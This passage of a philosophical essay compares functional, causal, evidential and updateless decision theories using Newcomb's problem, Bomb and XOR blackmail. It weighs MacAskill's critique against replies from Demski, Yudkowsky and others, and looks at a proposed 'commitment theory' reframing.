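| Payoff with the contents of B held fixed | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Average when the prediction varies only with the agent's procedure | $979,000 | −$1,000 | $979,010 |

A positive number means one-boxing does better. The first measure matches EDT in every column, the second matches CDT and the third matches FDT. Choosing one of these measures therefore amounts to choosing a theory, at least for these problems. MacAskill similarly says that followers of each theory can claim to get the most expected utility, since they disagree about what expected utility is.

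Attempts to find a more basic measure have met the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon (2022) proved that only CDT maximizes the expectation of an act's actual value, which he thinks should guide action. An FDT agent can accept the proof but deny that this quantity should guide it. Schwarz proposes asking which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, but the test ignores how an agent's policy affects which problems it faces. Schwarz admits that he cannot prove his test is better than one based on population averages.

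One defender of FDT replied that an experiment could settle at least the case against EDT. A thousand people would play XOR blackmail, half of them with termites. If the predictor is infallible, people who would pay lose $500,500 on average and people who would refuse lose $500,000. But among those who receive the letter, people who pay do far better. The experiment would produce both results, so people would still have to decide which average matters.

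### Acts and procedures

MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. CDT and EDT assess acts, while FDT, as he reads it, assesses decision procedures and counts an act as right if the best procedure would produce it. He compares this to rule consequentialism, an ethical theory that judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules.

He finds several different claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In some places they discuss how much utility FDT agents get, and in others how much an agent would get on average if it faced one problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they discuss what theories tend to achieve in practice, or how an agent would fare in worlds where it had observed something else. An agent can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. In Bomb, for example, an FDT agent does well in nearly all the worlds it considers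 but burns to death in the one it is in.

They also argue that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They add that it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory for their children's sake. MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world and on what the parent knows. A parent who has not seen inside box B should hope that the daughter one-boxes, but a parent who has seen inside should hope that she takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000 whatever B contains. If she might have the smoking lesion, her parents should hope that she follows EDT and abstains.

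In the last example, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would be good news about a daughter, but judging a choice by whether it would be good news is EDT's method, which they reject. If they asked instead which theory a parent should *teach* her, the argument would show only that FDT is often a good theory to instil in advance, since CDT also recommends teaching her to one-box before the predictor examines her. It wouldn't show that a two-boxer who is already facing the boxes chooses badly.

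In a comment on the *Critique*, Demski argues that one can assess an algorithm's output for a particular input, and so need not choose between assessing acts and assessing whole agents. Because this assessment concerns only the response to one situation, it avoids MacAskill's worry that nobody could run FDT all the time. Demski also thinks that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should consist of the best acts. CDT and EDT fail this test when they recommend that an agent use some other theory for later problems.

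As Demski says, MacAskill's distinction doesn't refute this view. But it does show that the view needs the premise that every act produced by the best procedure is right. Someone can agree that a certain procedure is the best one to have and still reject that premise. Global CDT, which evaluates acts and dispositions separately, is consistent because it rejects it. Demski's requirement that the two levels agree is attractive, since a theory that satisfies it gives an agent one piece of advice where global CDT gives two. But the requirement is a claim about what decision theory should do, and earnings cannot establish it.

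### Scoring by the prior

Demski also offered a more precise version of the claim that FDT does better. In Demski's view, FDT should choose as UDT does, and UDT gets the highest expected value under the prior probabilities that define the decision problem. MacAskill found it striking that the paper on FDT never mentions this criterion, and objected with an example about sandwiches.

Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but have since tasted both and learned you prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado has the higher expected value according to your prior, but you should obviously choose hummus.

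Demski answered that the criterion applies to policies, and that a policy can respond to what you learn. Suppose your prior gave a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and that your preferred sandwich is worth 10 to you and the other 6. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and always choosing hummus is worth 7.2. Tasting both and choosing the one you prefer is worth 10. The best policy by your prior is therefore to taste both, which means choosing hummus if you learn that you prefer it.

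This answers the objection. In the sandwich case, how you would respond to the taste doesn't affect which sandwich tastes better, so the best policy gives the same advice as updating on the evidence and then choosing. The two methods give different advice in Bomb and in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because there the agent's policy affects what the agent is likely to see. A criticism of scoring by the prior has to use a case of that kind.

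Demski thinks the criterion also removes the need to define fairness, at least for problems one can represent as a single-player game tree. Such a tree shows each move the player or chance can make, what the player knows at each point, and the final payoffs. It can't represent a demon who pays people for following a particular theory, because the payoffs depend only on the moves. UDT picks the plan with the highest expected value for the whole tree. Unlike CDT, it doesn't also require each part of the plan to be best once the player reaches that part.

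The difficulty returns when we draw the tree. A defender of UDT can represent a perfect simulation as an earlier move by the same player, who cannot tell it apart from the real choice, and one-boxing is then the best plan. Under the same criterion, two-boxing is best by $1,000 if a causal decision theorist represents the prediction as a chance move that fills box B with some fixed probability q. Scoring by the prior gives a clear answer once people agree about what the prediction depends on, but it does not determine which tree is correct. Demski acknowledges that it also leaves games with several players and uncertainty about mathematics unresolved.

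UDT's success by this measure is also no evidence for UDT, since the theory consists of maximizing that measure. But the measure does make the claim to "get the most utility" precise, so a critic of taking Left in Bomb can't dismiss the claim as vague. The critic has to argue that an agent should stop caring about its prior once it has seen the bomb.

### Commitment theory

A July 2026 blog post suggested resolving this deadlock by describing FDT as "commitment theory". Both sides accept that people can benefit from binding themselves in advance, so the author asks readers to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory could then be the study of which choices are rational, and commitment theory the study of how people should bind their future selves to choices that may be irrational. The author claims that commitment theory gives the same practical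 advice as FDT without implying that it is rational to burn to death.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran took a similar view in reply. Easwaran thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational algorithm, and that in Newcomb problems the rational algorithm does not produce the rational act. If so, much of the dispute is about the word "rational", and both sides could stop using it and agree about the payoffs.

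Yudkowsky rejected both accounts. He replied to Easwaran that FDT compares different outputs of one fixed algorithm, not different algorithms. He also objected that a CDT agent who makes the general commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, which makes an exception for predictors who examined it before it committed. The author answered that this hardly matters for people, because nobody predicts them in enough detail to tell such similar commitments apart. That is plausible, but the two theories still differ, and the exception puts an agent at a disadvantage if someone else has kept its original source code.

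The new name also doesn't settle which commitments would have been good. An evidential decision theorist would say that a commitment to one-box is good even when the predictor bases the prediction on a gene, while CDT and FDT imply that it is useless. The author recognizes this and treats the choice between kinds of dependence as a separate question. Commitment theory therefore covers only one of the two differences between FDT and CDT, which is that FDT still considers scenarios that the agent's observations have ruled out. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agents have observed nothing that a commitment would require them to disregard, and they still have to decide whether their choices depend on each other.

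To test whether the rest of the dispute is verbal, we can drop the word "rational" and see whether any disagreement about what to do remains. Suppose a woman who has never heard of Newcomb's problem and has made no commitments finds two transparent boxes, both full, and asks for advice. A causal decision theorist will tell her to take both, and a follower of FDT will tell her to leave the $1,000. She can't follow both. Commitment theory gives her little guidance because she has no past promise to keep, so its advice matches FDT's only for people who have already made the commitment.

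Even people who have committed to taking one box may face a real choice. If the commitment makes it impossible to take both boxes, they have nothing left to decide, but most human resolutions are weaker than that. One reader of the post would pay a few hundred dollars to honor what a past self would have wanted, but would not burn to death for it. Someone who can still break the commitment needs to know whether to keep it, and calling the subject "commitment theory" doesn't answer that question.

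Wei Dai objected to the proposal for a related reason. He did not want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a simpler account on which they should always do what is rational. The post's author partly agrees, and offered commitment theory as a starting point for discussion, not a final view. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series by the same author, argues that the full case for FDT-style reasoning requires metaphysical claims, and defends those claims. A causal decision theorist who rejects them can still make the general commitment now, because it can influence predictors who have not yet examined her.
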